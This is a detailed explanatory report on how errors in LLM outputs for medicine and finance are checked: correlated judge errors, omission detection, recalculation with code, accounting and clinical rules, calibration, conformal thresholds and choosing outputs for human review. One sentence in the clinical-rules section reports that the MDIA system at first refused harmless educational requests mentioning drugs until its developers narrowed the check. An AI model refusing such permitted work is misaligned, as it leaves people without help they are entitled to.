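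In a four-week trial with 24 analysts at one firm, Guo and colleagues reported a false negative rate of 3.8%, much lower than on the test set. That rate includes only the 27 misses that the analysts noticed. Near misses are the errors the analysts were least likely to notice, so the real rate was probably higher.

### When the checker shares the model's mistakes

A checker built on an LLM may misread a record the same way as the model that wrote the summary. For example, the clinical tool in Africa that expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" guessed from its training data. A second model with similar training could make the same guess and approve the claim. In the original VeriFact experiment, the same Llama model wrote the accounts, split them into claims and judged them.

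Several studies show that language models make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this across many models, and the overlap was substantially greater among accurate models and among models from the same developer. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as independent checks on one another.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of ten LLM judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard formula for combining *n* equally correlated sources gives the number of independent sources they are worth:

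*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Adding more judges helps very little. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. If ten models all approve a dose, the user has much less evidence than ten independent opinions would provide.

Using a different model for the check should still remove errors specific to one developer's models, but not those common to most models. Even using a different kind of judge may not remove these shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with two specialised decision models on scoring tasks. The LLMs also made nearly all the confident errors that one of the decision models made. The results could not show whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or unclear scoring rules.

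A checker can also catch errors caused by missing evidence if it searches the record itself. Suppose the writing model received a January note listing ibuprofen but not the March note in which the doctor stopped it. A checker given only the January note will approve "she takes ibuprofen", but one that searches the whole record can find the March note, even if the same model does the judging. Duke's false alarms show, however, that the checker's search can fail too.

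FinGround checks claims with a small model trained for the task. Training makes the model faster and cheaper, but not necessarily independent of GPT-4o, which labelled its 3,200 training examples. The model could therefore have learned GPT-4o's mistakes. To test this, three experts labelled 200 examples without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The small model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.8% on these examples, close to its overall 91.4%. The score fell to about 88% on answers written by models from other developers, so a firm that changes the model writing its answers should test the checker again.

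Human labels provide evidence that does not come from a model. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. *CARE* uses labelled cases to decide how suspicious a sentence must look before the checker flags it. The hospital chooses the largest acceptable share of summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence, such as 15%, and the software sets the threshold to stay within that limit. In tests on five kinds of document, that share averaged between 6% and 13%, and the checker flagged between 8% and 24% of summary sentences.

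That guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels used for calibration. In CARE's main experiments, GPT-5 produced the labels and GPT-5 mini did the checking, so the two could share mistakes that calibration would not reveal. For this reason, CARE also compares the flags with clinicians' labels on 46 documents, where the checker caught 88% of the unsupported sentences that clinicians had identified. A hospital can avoid relying on a model's labels by having its own clinicians label the calibration cases. Those cases should come from the hospital's own records, because the threshold is valid only for documents like those used to set it.

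### Searching for omissions in reverse

A claim check, like a source link, covers only what is in the output, so it cannot reveal omissions. Simply asking a model whether anything is missing does not work well either.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of accurate notes from medical consultations, removing a fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored the originals and the copies against the transcripts. They scored the damaged copy below the original for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations, but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions. Guessing would give 50%. For a judge that the researchers' company, Composo, uses in its product, the figure for omissions was 52%.

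Telling the judges to look for missing information, asking them eight times and rewriting their instructions did not produce a usable detector of omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because an omission leaves the model no text to examine. The eight judges ran without extended reasoning, which may have hurt their performance. A Gemini judge that did use it flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of the complete ones.

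In the reverse check, the model first lists the facts in the source without looking at the output, then searches the output for each one. For the woman with kidney disease, the list might include her penicillin allergy, her latest kidney test and the decision to stop ibuprofen. If the summary does not mention the allergy, the model flags the allergy as missing.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions:

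| Reverse check | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Both steps in one set of instructions | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better version missed nearly two-thirds of the damaged notes. Both versions performed poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding mentioned only in the diagnosis. An advantage of the version with separate steps is that each flag identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can confirm it quickly.

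A reverse check must also decide which facts matter, because a good note leaves many out. One simple version listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. CARE uses an LLM to score the importance of each source sentence, and it caught about 90% of labelled omissions. But on long hospital records it flagged an average of 236 of 359 sentences for review, so the clinician would still have to read about two-thirds of the record.

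In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians list the facts that a summary must contain. Such a list is useful for testing a tool on chosen cases, but a clinician would have to read each new patient's record before writing one. A financial firm could prepare more of its list in advance, because annual reports follow a regular structure. An analyst could require every answer about operating margin to mention restatements and one-off costs, and would then catch the omission of the manufacturer's £11 million charge.

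In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead learn what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were in wide use. For 5,000 hospital stays, they had GPT-5 mini mark which sentences in the notes the clinician's summary reflected. They then trained a small model to predict which sentences would be marked. For a new patient, this model ranks the sentences in the notes. An LLM then checks the draft summary against the top 100 and flags any it doesn't cover as possible omissions. The whole check took less than 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents.

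Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 patients. They did the same for a system that used an LLM to judge importance.

| Possible omissions, out of 250 | OmitEHR | LLM judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |

In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians considered meaningful. That makes it a promising aid to review, although the clinicians saw a short LLM-written explanation with each candidate omission, which may have influenced them. They often disagreed about what a summary should include, so no checker could fully satisfy both.

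The study did not measure recall, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient to find every omission. The limit of 100 sentences excluded, on average, nearly half of the sentences that clinicians' own summaries had reflected, though some of these probably repeated facts found elsewhere in the notes. OmitEHR also learns clinicians' habits, including bad ones. If doctors at a hospital have usually left a patient's home circumstances out of their summaries, the model will learn to rank those details low, and the checker is unlikely to flag their absence.

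## Recalculating figures and applying rules

A model that checks another model's numbers may repeat its mistakes. Ordinary program code avoids this problem in arithmetic, because it divides 44 by 440 the same way every time. But the result will still be wrong if the code is given the wrong numbers, so a tool also needs to check the inputs.

### How the model and the software divide the work

Suppose an analyst asks for the manufacturer's operating margin in 2025. The model picks the formula, operating profit divided by revenue, and finds the inputs, 44 and 440, in the annual report. Program code does the division. Rules then check, for example, that both inputs cover the same year and use the same unit.

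In *VerifiQuant*, Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) measured the effect of removing arithmetic from the model's task. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 250 finance questions that included all the necessary numbers.

| Method | Correct | Wrong number | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates | 77.6% | 18.0% | 4.4% |
| Model writes code, software runs it | 91.2% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Same, with up to four stored formulas to consult | 96.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

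The last result assumes a very good formula library, since the researchers built theirs from the formulas behind these questions.

Code also returns a number when a question has no valid answer. The VerifiQuant system stores each formula with its required inputs, permitted ranges and any conventions that a question might not specify. Software checks the inputs before it runs the formula. For example, one loan formula accepts only interest rates below 1, so entering 6% as 6 instead of 0.06 stops the calculation.

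The researchers altered 80 questions so that no single number was a valid answer, for instance by removing an input. VerifiQuant still gave a number for 10.4% of them, compared with 48.8% for the model that wrote code with stored formulas. Adding a list of the kinds of checks VerifiQuant uses to that model's instructions lowered its rate only to 27.5%.

This caution also led VerifiQuant to decline 16% of the valid questions. The altered questions favoured VerifiQuant because they broke its stored rules. On a separate set of 80 questions labelled by people with finance training, it answered only seven of the 34 answerable questions, mostly because its library had no suitable formula.

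### Which errors recalculation catches

The manufacturer's true margin for 2025 is 44 ÷ 440, or 10%. A tool can get it wrong in five ways:

| Error | Example | Does repeating the calculation catch it? | What else can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 44 ÷ 440 = 9% | Yes | |
| Input | Reads profit as 54 and reports 12.3% | No | Comparison with the source cell |
| Formula | Divides by 2024 revenue and reports 11% | No | A formula from a trusted list |
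| Unit | Enters revenue in thousands and profit in millions, and reports 0.01% | No | Unit labels or a plausible range |
| Period | Uses both figures for 2024 and reports 12% | No | The date at the top of the column |

Repeating the tool's calculation catches only arithmetic errors. An independent recalculation can catch all five, because it takes the inputs from the source and the formula from a trusted list. Suppliers may call either one "recalculation", so a buyer should ask where the checker gets its inputs.

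### A current ratio that seems to rise

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a company has become better able to pay its short-term debts. The balance sheet gives these figures:

| £ million | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Current assets | 240 | 210 |
| Current liabilities | 160 | 150 |
| Current ratio | 1.50 | 1.40 |

The ratio fell from 1.50 to 1.40 (210 ÷ 150), but the tool misreads 150 as 130, calculates 210 ÷ 130 = 1.62 and reports a rise. In the Fin-RATE case, a model also reversed a trend when it invented balance-sheet numbers.

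This answer passes an arithmetic check, because 240 ÷ 160 is 1.50, 210 ÷ 130 is 1.62 and 1.62 is larger than 1.50. It also passes a plausible-range check, since 1.62 is an ordinary current ratio.

A checker can catch the error by comparing the figure with the source cell. It looks up current liabilities for year two, finds 150 and rejects 130. But it has to find and read the cell independently. If software misread the figure when converting a scanned page into text, a checker that uses the same text will also find 130.

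Adding up the components catches a misread total only if the tool also extracted those components. Suppose the company owes suppliers £90 million, lenders £40 million and the tax office £20 million. These add up to £150 million, so an extracted total of £130 million fails the check. If the tool extracted only the total, the check can't be run. An incomplete list is even worse, because if the tax is missing, the other components add up to £130 million and seem to confirm the misreading.

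*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) automates the comparison with the source. Companies tag the figures in their SEC filings using a machine-readable format called XBRL, which records each figure's meaning, period and unit. VeriFin looks up the tagged values and takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, but never from the answer it is checking. It allows a difference of half a unit in the last reported digit, which is £0.5 million for a figure reported in whole millions. If it cannot establish the inputs or the formula, it gives no verdict.

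In tests with six models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer that was known to be wrong, but it did reject correct ones. On one set of 600 questions, GPT-5.5 gave three wrong answers. VeriFin rejected all three, along with 37 correct answers, for a precision of 7.5%. In one false alarm in the tests, it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for 2026. The checker can therefore misread information, as the tool it checks can, although here this led to extra work and not to an accepted error.

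The 600 questions also suited VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built them from the calculation relationships in XBRL filings. On 403 questions from another dataset, VeriFin returned no verdict for 80 of GPT-5.5's answers.

### What accounting rules catch

Accounting rules can reveal errors even when there is no reference answer. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its shareholders' equity. Net income must be the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement, and closing cash must match the balance sheet. If a tool misreads one of these numbers, the figures it extracted may break these rules.

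*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested how well such rules and LLMs find contradictions in financial statements. The benchmark contains statements from 43 large American companies and 1,942 altered copies, each with one changed number. Panda ran the rule-based checkers on the full set and the LLMs on a sample of 43 clean statements and 62 altered ones.

| Checker | Errors caught | Clean statements flagged |
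|---|---|---|
| 15 exact rules | 52.8% | 0% |
| 30 rules | 100% | 100% |
| Nine of the 14 LLM runs | 98–100% | 95–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after rounding | 79% | 0% |

The 15 exact rules missed nearly half of the errors because many of the changed numbers did not appear in any rule. The rules caught every error in the links between statements, but only 31% of errors in sums within a statement and 14% of inconsistencies between years. The size of the error hardly mattered, since any change to a covered number broke a rule. When Panda allowed differences of up to 1%, recall fell to 38.6%. The rules raised no false alarms because Panda chose ones that held exactly in the clean statements, and had calculated some missing figures to make them hold.

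Some of the 30 rules wrongly assumed that a statement lists every component of a total. One required capital expenditure (spending on things like buildings and equipment) to equal all cash flow from investing. But that cash flow also includes acquisitions and sales of investments, so the two figures could differ by more than 1,000% in a correct statement. Every clean statement broke at least one rule. A checker that flags every statement has perfect recall, but an analyst can't use its flags to tell which statements contain errors.

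Most of the LLMs made the same mistake of expecting the items in a simplified statement to add up to the total. Panda examined 41 false alarms by GPT-4.1 and found that the arithmetic was correct in 39 of them, so a calculator would not have prevented those. For Cisco, the model added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion was in items that the statement didn't show, such as prepaid expenses. The instructions may have contributed to the mistake, because they gave every model a checklist that included simplified sums. Better instructions might therefore reduce the false alarms, so the 95% to 100% figures are a poor guide to how these models would perform in a carefully designed product.

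Changing a value by a small percentage could turn $532 million into $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes flagged the odd decimals instead of a contradiction. After Panda rounded the altered values, the model caught 49 of the 62 errors, or 79%, which is the better estimate of its ability. It flagged none of the 43 clean statements, but with so few, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

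Two later models from the same developer, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged every clean statement. A firm that upgrades the model in its checker should therefore retest the checker on statements the firm knows are correct.

FinVerBench is easier than real work partly because each altered statement has a single random error, which usually contradicts the numbers around it. Real errors can change many numbers together. If a tool copies the whole 2024 column into an answer about 2025, every total still adds up and the figures pass all the exact rules that apply within a single year. Someone who falsifies accounts will also try to keep the totals consistent. The benchmark's statements are also tidy text, without the footnotes and complicated tables of a real filing.

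### LAVA and the checking of mortgage documents

Banks apply similar rules to documents from their customers. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Canadian bank BMO developed and tested on mortgage applications. It checks payslips, tax forms, bank statements and other documents against rules that the bank's experts wrote in ordinary language. One rule requires the closing balance on a bank statement to equal the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals.

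LAVA first converts each scan into structured text that preserves the tables. If a rule requires arithmetic, the model copies the stated total from the document and writes a formula with the numbers that should produce that total. A calculator runs the formula. A second model then checks that the formula fits the rule, and if it doesn't, the first model can rewrite the formula up to twice. For rules without arithmetic, the model gives the verdict itself.

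The calculator guarantees only that the formula gives the right result for the numbers in it. Shu and colleagues illustrate the gap with a payslip that lists five deductions and a total of 7,633.44. The deductions actually add up to 7,733.44:

1,427.28 + 4,683.88 + 344.28 + 660.50 + 617.50 = 7,733.44.

The payslip should fail, but if the model writes 560.50 instead of 660.50, the sum matches the stated total and the payslip passes. The calculator adds correctly, but the invented input hides the error that the rule was meant to find.

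The test used about 1,000 documents and an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hardest arithmetic rules had extra conditions, such as how to round or when to use a stated subtotal. On these, LAVA was wrong 7% of the time, compared with 56% when the model did the calculation itself. LAVA made no calculation errors on these rules, but 5% of its outputs contained an invented value, formula or claim. Replacing the structured version of the scan with plain text raised the share of wrong outputs from 7% to 48%, even though LAVA still used the calculator. LAVA didn't use the calculator for rules that required several steps of logic, and it got 28% of those wrong.

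BMO's own staff ran this evaluation on private documents, so outsiders cannot repeat it. But its results fit the pattern in the payslip example. Once software does the arithmetic, most of the remaining risk is in reading the document and choosing the formula.

### Formal logic before and after the model writes

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system, developed at the University of Bamberg, that helps an expert write damage reports on medical devices for insurers and courts. The system applies formal rules before the language model writes anything, then compares the finished text with the source.

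The first set of rules decides whether the model has enough information to start. For a description of the damage, one rule accepts either of two combinations:

- the type of device, its serial number and its category; or
- its category, a description of the damage and the party involved.

Software breaks the rule into its alternatives and tests each one, a method logicians call a tableau. If the serial number is missing, the first alternative fails but the second may still succeed. For rules of this kind, the method is mathematically guaranteed to reach the right verdict. The guarantee covers only the encoded conditions, so if the rule checks only that a serial number is present, a wrong number will pass.

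After the model has written its text, the system compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly. It recognises 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, but flags the identifier BF-1HTJO, which ends in the letter O, if the source has BF-1HTJ0, which ends in a zero. For ordinary sentences, it uses scores that measure how similar they are to the source. Sigloch and Benzmüller ran 100 tests of each part, with deliberate errors and omissions:

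| Content | Method | Missing content caught | Invented content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Formal logic | 100% | Not applicable |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Exact matching | 90% | 83% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 90% | 76% |
| Statements | Similarity scores | 65% | 72% |

Exact matching can miss an altered date or number because the software first has to recognise the value in the text, and its patterns don't cover every way of writing one. The percentages measure only recall. Without a false positive rate, a hospital or bank can't tell how many correct statements its staff would have to recheck. The system has also been tested on only one kind of report, with one expert, so the percentages may not hold for patient records or company filings.

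### Rules for patient records

Clinicians use formulas to estimate kidney function, set doses and score the severity of an illness. Software can run these calculations, but the inputs are often in free-text notes instead of a table.

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a small program for each of 55 medical calculators. A smaller model then extracted the inputs from each patient's note, and the program calculated the result. This method gave the right answer in 86.7% of 1,100 cases. The same smaller model scored 69.5% when the researchers trained it to do the whole task itself, and the best result from prompting a model with one worked example was 62.7%.

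The smaller model extracted 97.5% of the inputs correctly, but the calculators need about six inputs each. If extraction errors are independent, all six inputs will be right only about 86% of the time. This roughly matches the overall accuracy, although some inputs don't affect the answer and some errors came from the programs.

*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) tested older, smaller models on the same 55 calculators. When the researchers supplied the correct formula and inputs, the larger of their two main models scored 83.5% with its own arithmetic and 90.5% when it wrote code. When it had to recall the formula and find the inputs itself, its code was right only 44.7% of the time. Given the right inputs, hand-written programs were correct in all 440 cases tested, but they covered only 22 of the calculators.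 The researchers recommend using verified programs where they exist, model-written code for other calculations, and no answer where neither is trustworthy. A hospital can follow this advice most easily for the few formulas its staff use every day.

Even a verified program can contain an outdated formula. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16 of the 55 calculators, including four that current guidelines had replaced. A program should therefore show which version of a formula it uses.

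Other clinical rules test individual entries. Each catches some errors and lets similar ones through:

| Rule | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A value in mg/dL in a formula that expects mmol/L | A wrong unit in the record itself |
| Plausible range | Potassium of 35 instead of 3.5 | Potassium of 5.0 instead of 3.5 |
| Dose limit | Ramipril at 50 mg a day instead of 5 mg | Ramipril at 2.5 mg a day instead of 5 mg |
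| Date order | A medicine that stops before it starts | A test result from the wrong hospital stay |
| Medication lists | Ibuprofen in the summary after the doctor stopped it | A medicine that is wrong on both lists |

**Units** should be checked even when the inputs are correct. In Ocampo Osorio and colleagues' tests, models sometimes made up conversions for values that didn't need them. Software can prevent this by storing each value with its unit and converting it only with a fixed table. The researchers also warn that other countries' units and date formats could cause further errors, which their test did not measure because it used American conventions.

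**Date rules** must account for which event a value belongs to. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of an earlier version of this calculator test, found that models sometimes took a value from the wrong hospital admission when a note described several. Such a value can have a valid date and pass a check that events are in order. A stricter rule would require every input to be dated within the current stay.

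Dose limits have to account for the patient. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a system for traditional Chinese medicine that checks each prescription against maximum doses for 15 toxic herbs, lists of herbs that must not be combined, and 14 herbs banned in pregnancy. It sends prescriptions for children under 14 and adults over 70 to a person. If a prescription breaks a rule, the system generates a new one instead of silently changing the dose. This is useful because a changed dose might meet the limit but still be wrong for the patient.

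Systems can also apply drug rules in the wrong situation. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system that checks medicines against the patient's condition. For example, if instructions recommend loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, to someone with a fever, the system can block them or add a warning. At first, it also refused harmless educational requests that mentioned drugs, so its developers limited the check to prescriptions, discharge handouts and similar documents. *MDIA* also cites a 2025 NHS evaluation of an LLM for medication safety. The model detected every clinical issue but fully resolved only 46.9% of cases, mainly because it applied guidelines without considering the patient's circumstances.

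**Comparing medication lists** can reveal a conflict without showing which list is right. Suppose the summary for the 71-year-old woman lists ibuprofen, but her current prescriptions do not. Her doctor stopped it in March, so the summary may be out of date. Or she may have started buying it without a prescription, so the prescription list would be incomplete. The rule should show both entries with their dates, and the doctor should ask her what she takes.

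## Deciding which outputs a person should check

Source links, claim checks and recalculation often leave a question that only a person can settle, such as whether the woman with kidney disease still takes ibuprofen. Most hospitals and banks don't have the staff to recheck every output in full, so they have to choose what to check. That choice should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how good the reviewer is.

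### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose checking one answer takes £2 of an analyst's time. An error that gets through costs the firm £500 on average, and the analyst catches 80% of the errors in the answers she checks. If *p* is the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from an error, *d* the probability that review catches it and *c* the cost of review, then review pays when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

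The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. In this example, it exceeds the cost of the review when *p* is above 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%, so the firm should check any answer with more than one chance in 200 of being wrong.

| Situation | Review pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5% |
| An error costs £5,000 | 0.05% |
| An error costs £50 | 5% |
| The reviewer catches only 40% of errors | 1% |

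With a reviewer who catches fewer errors, each check prevents less loss, so the threshold for checking rises and fewer answers get checked. The unchecked answers are no safer than before, so the firm may do better to improve the check, for example by showing the source cell beside each figure.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide. Hospitals will find *L* hard to express in pounds, but they can use harm ratings like those of Asgari and colleagues instead. The worse the possible harm, the lower the probability at which a check is worthwhile. If reviewers don't have time for every worthwhile check, they should start with those that prevent the most harm per minute.

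### Estimating the chance of an error

The hard part of the rule is estimating *p*. The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence, but models tend to give nearly everything a high score. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini judged whether each change in a cancer patient's drugs began a new line of treatment. It rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 96% of these decisions, so the ratings gave reviewers little help in choosing which ones to check.

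As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that could come next. If it gave "44" a probability of 55% and "48" a probability of 40%, the choice was close, even though the finished sentence looks certain. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities predicted correct answers better than stated confidence for every model tested, though the difference was slight for GPT-4o. Token probabilities are not available for some leading models, according to *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026).

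Software can also run the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. It first groups them by meaning, since "revenue grew by 10%" and "sales rose by a tenth" are the same answer. Two answers go in the same group if a language model classifies each as implying the other. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". These form three groups, with one half, one quarter and one quarter of the answers. Semantic entropy, a standard measure of spread, is the sum of −*q* log₂ *q* over the groups, where *q* is each group's share of the answers. Here it is 1.5. It would be zero if all four answers agreed and 2 if all four differed.

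Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, as with the investment recommendations that changed on rereading and the Epic summaries that changed when regenerated. Agreement is much weaker evidence. If a tool always reads the 2024 column when asked about 2025, every run will give the same wrong margin and the entropy will be zero. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) ran questions about company filings eight more times on each of three small models. When all eight new answers matched the original, 15% to 23% of the answers were still wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets.

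Rewording the question does not solve this either. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best model gave 78 wrong answers to 1,664 questions about patients. The researchers also asked each question in different words, and only 38 pairs of answers had one right and one wrong. So for at least 40 of the 78 errors, the model also answered the reworded question incorrectly.

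A different model may not repeat the error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable each word of the first model's answer is. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from clinical trials and sends a person any table cell on which its extraction agents disagree. The models should answer separately. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), an error limit that should have held for 90% of answers held for only 74% when models first saw other models agree on a wrong answer. Models that answer separately still share some mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found with their panel of judges.

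The last option is to train a predictor on outputs that people have already marked right or wrong. Wang's predictor, called a probe, uses the numbers a model computes internally while generating an output. The probe adds almost no computation, but a firm can use one only with a model it runs itself.

Oni and colleagues' predictor doesn't need access to the model's internals. It groups similar treatment changes and counts how often clinicians overturned the model's decisions in each group. It combines these counts with an initial estimate of the overturn rate, which is weighted as four cases and so matters most when there are few reviews. If the initial estimate is 10% and clinicians have overturned 6 of 16 similar decisions, the new estimate is (6 + 4 × 0.10) / (16 + 4), or 32%.

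### Calibration

An estimate of *p* is only useful in the cost rule if it matches how often the tool is wrong. A model is calibrated if, among answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. These invented results for 1,000 answers show an overconfident tool:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
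| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The gaps are 5, 10 and 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each row, which is 7 points, or 0.07.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, measured calibration error for six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. The error ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. The average error across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so chance explains some of that difference, but a hospital should still check calibration separately for each kind of work.

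A well-calibrated confidence score may still not help a reviewer decide which answers to check. If a tool gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its wrong answers have the same score as its right ones.

A very low error threshold also takes many checks to verify. To be 95% sure that a group of outputs has an error rate below 0.5%, a firm would have to check about 600 of them and find no errors.

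### Selective answering and conformal methods

In selective answering, the tool releases an output only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise withholds it or sends it to a person. With a threshold of 90%, the invented tool would release 600 answers, 60 of them wrong, and send 400 to review. If reviewers caught all 140 errors in those 400, the firm could describe the remaining 60 in three ways:

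- 10% of the released answers are wrong.
- 30% of the tool's errors escaped review.
- 6% of all answers are still wrong.

All three are correct, so a buyer needs to know which one a supplier is quoting. Raising the threshold would leave fewer errors but send more correct answers to review.

A threshold that worked on past cases may do worse on new ones by chance. Conformal methods allow for this with a small safety margin. *CARE*, for example, limits the share of summaries that contain an unsupported sentence without a flag. Suppose a hospital has labelled 99 past summaries and accepts a limit of 15%. The software tries each threshold and counts the summaries, *k*, in which at least one unsupported sentence escapes. It then picks the threshold with the fewest flags for which

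(*k* + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ 0.15.

So *k* can be at most 14. The 1 is added because the next summary could be a failure. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a different margin, based on a confidence interval, to limit the error rate among released answers.

The limit in *CARE* is an average over all summaries, so the rate on one ward or for one group of patients can be higher. It also covers only what the labels count as an error. To test such labels, radiologists in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) judged 970 generated reports against the X-rays. Earlier conformal systems had decided which reports were acceptable with a program called CheXbert, which compares a generated report's findings with those in the original report. CheXbert's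 scores showed no positive relationship with the radiologists' verdicts. It counts a missed collapsed lung and an invented minor bone change as one error each, and the radiologists rejected 30 of the 97 original reports it used as the standard.

This affected how much the radiologists would have to read. The conformal methods were meant to select a few of ten draft reports for each patient and include an acceptable one for at least 70% of patients. With thresholds set using CheXbert, one method selected about five drafts and included an acceptable one for 67% to 68% of patients. Another exceeded the target but kept more than nine drafts on average, so it saved almost no reading.

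### When new cases do not resemble old ones

Conformal methods assume that new cases come from the same mix as the past cases used to set the threshold. A hospital that opens a children's ward, or starts receiving patients from another region, may break that assumption. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme example with statistical models that predict kidney disease. The models' conformal predictions should have included the true answer for 90% of patients, but included it for only 22% to 25% of patients from a new hospital population.

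A threshold can also fail after a smaller change, such as a switch to longer documents, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. When researchers set *CARE*'s threshold on short hospital records and applied it to long ones, 17.5% of summaries contained an unflagged unsupported sentence, above the 15% limit.

In finance, an accounting change can have the same effect. If a new rule requires companies to count leases as debt, the manufacturer's reported debt rises even though it has borrowed nothing more. A tool that compares the two years may report new borrowing with the same high confidence as when both years used the same definition. The answer would still pass the old threshold because the past cases contained no errors of this kind.

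It is hard to predict how much a change in the data will weaken a conformal guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic, again without LLMs. The share of cases in which the guarantee held fell by less than 1% on some tasks and more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks but gave little indication of which would fail badly. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial remedy, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This weighting cannot help much with a new accounting rule until the firm has some labelled cases under that rule.

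### How many errors remain in the unreviewed outputs

Oni and colleagues simulated review for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose treatment histories clinicians had already classified. A patient counted as wrong if the model made at least one mistake in the history. The researchers compared ways of choosing whom to review, using repeated samples of 100 patients:

| Who is reviewed first | Patients reviewed before 5% of all patients remained wrong | Unreviewed patients still wrong after 42% had been reviewed |
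|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence, learned from clinicians' reviews | 44.6% | 9.1% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% | 16.7% |
| Random patients | 81.9% | 29.0% |
| Only patients known to be wrong | 29.8% | 0% |

The learned score saved a lot of work, but the 5% target understates the risk for someone using an unreviewed history. After clinicians had reviewed 42% of patients, about one in eleven of the others still had an error. A real team would also need to review more patients than the table suggests, because it cannot tell when the true error rate reaches 5%. The method's own estimate did not fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients. Stopping there would be cautious, since the true rate was by then 2.1%. With a stated level of confidence, the estimate reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients.

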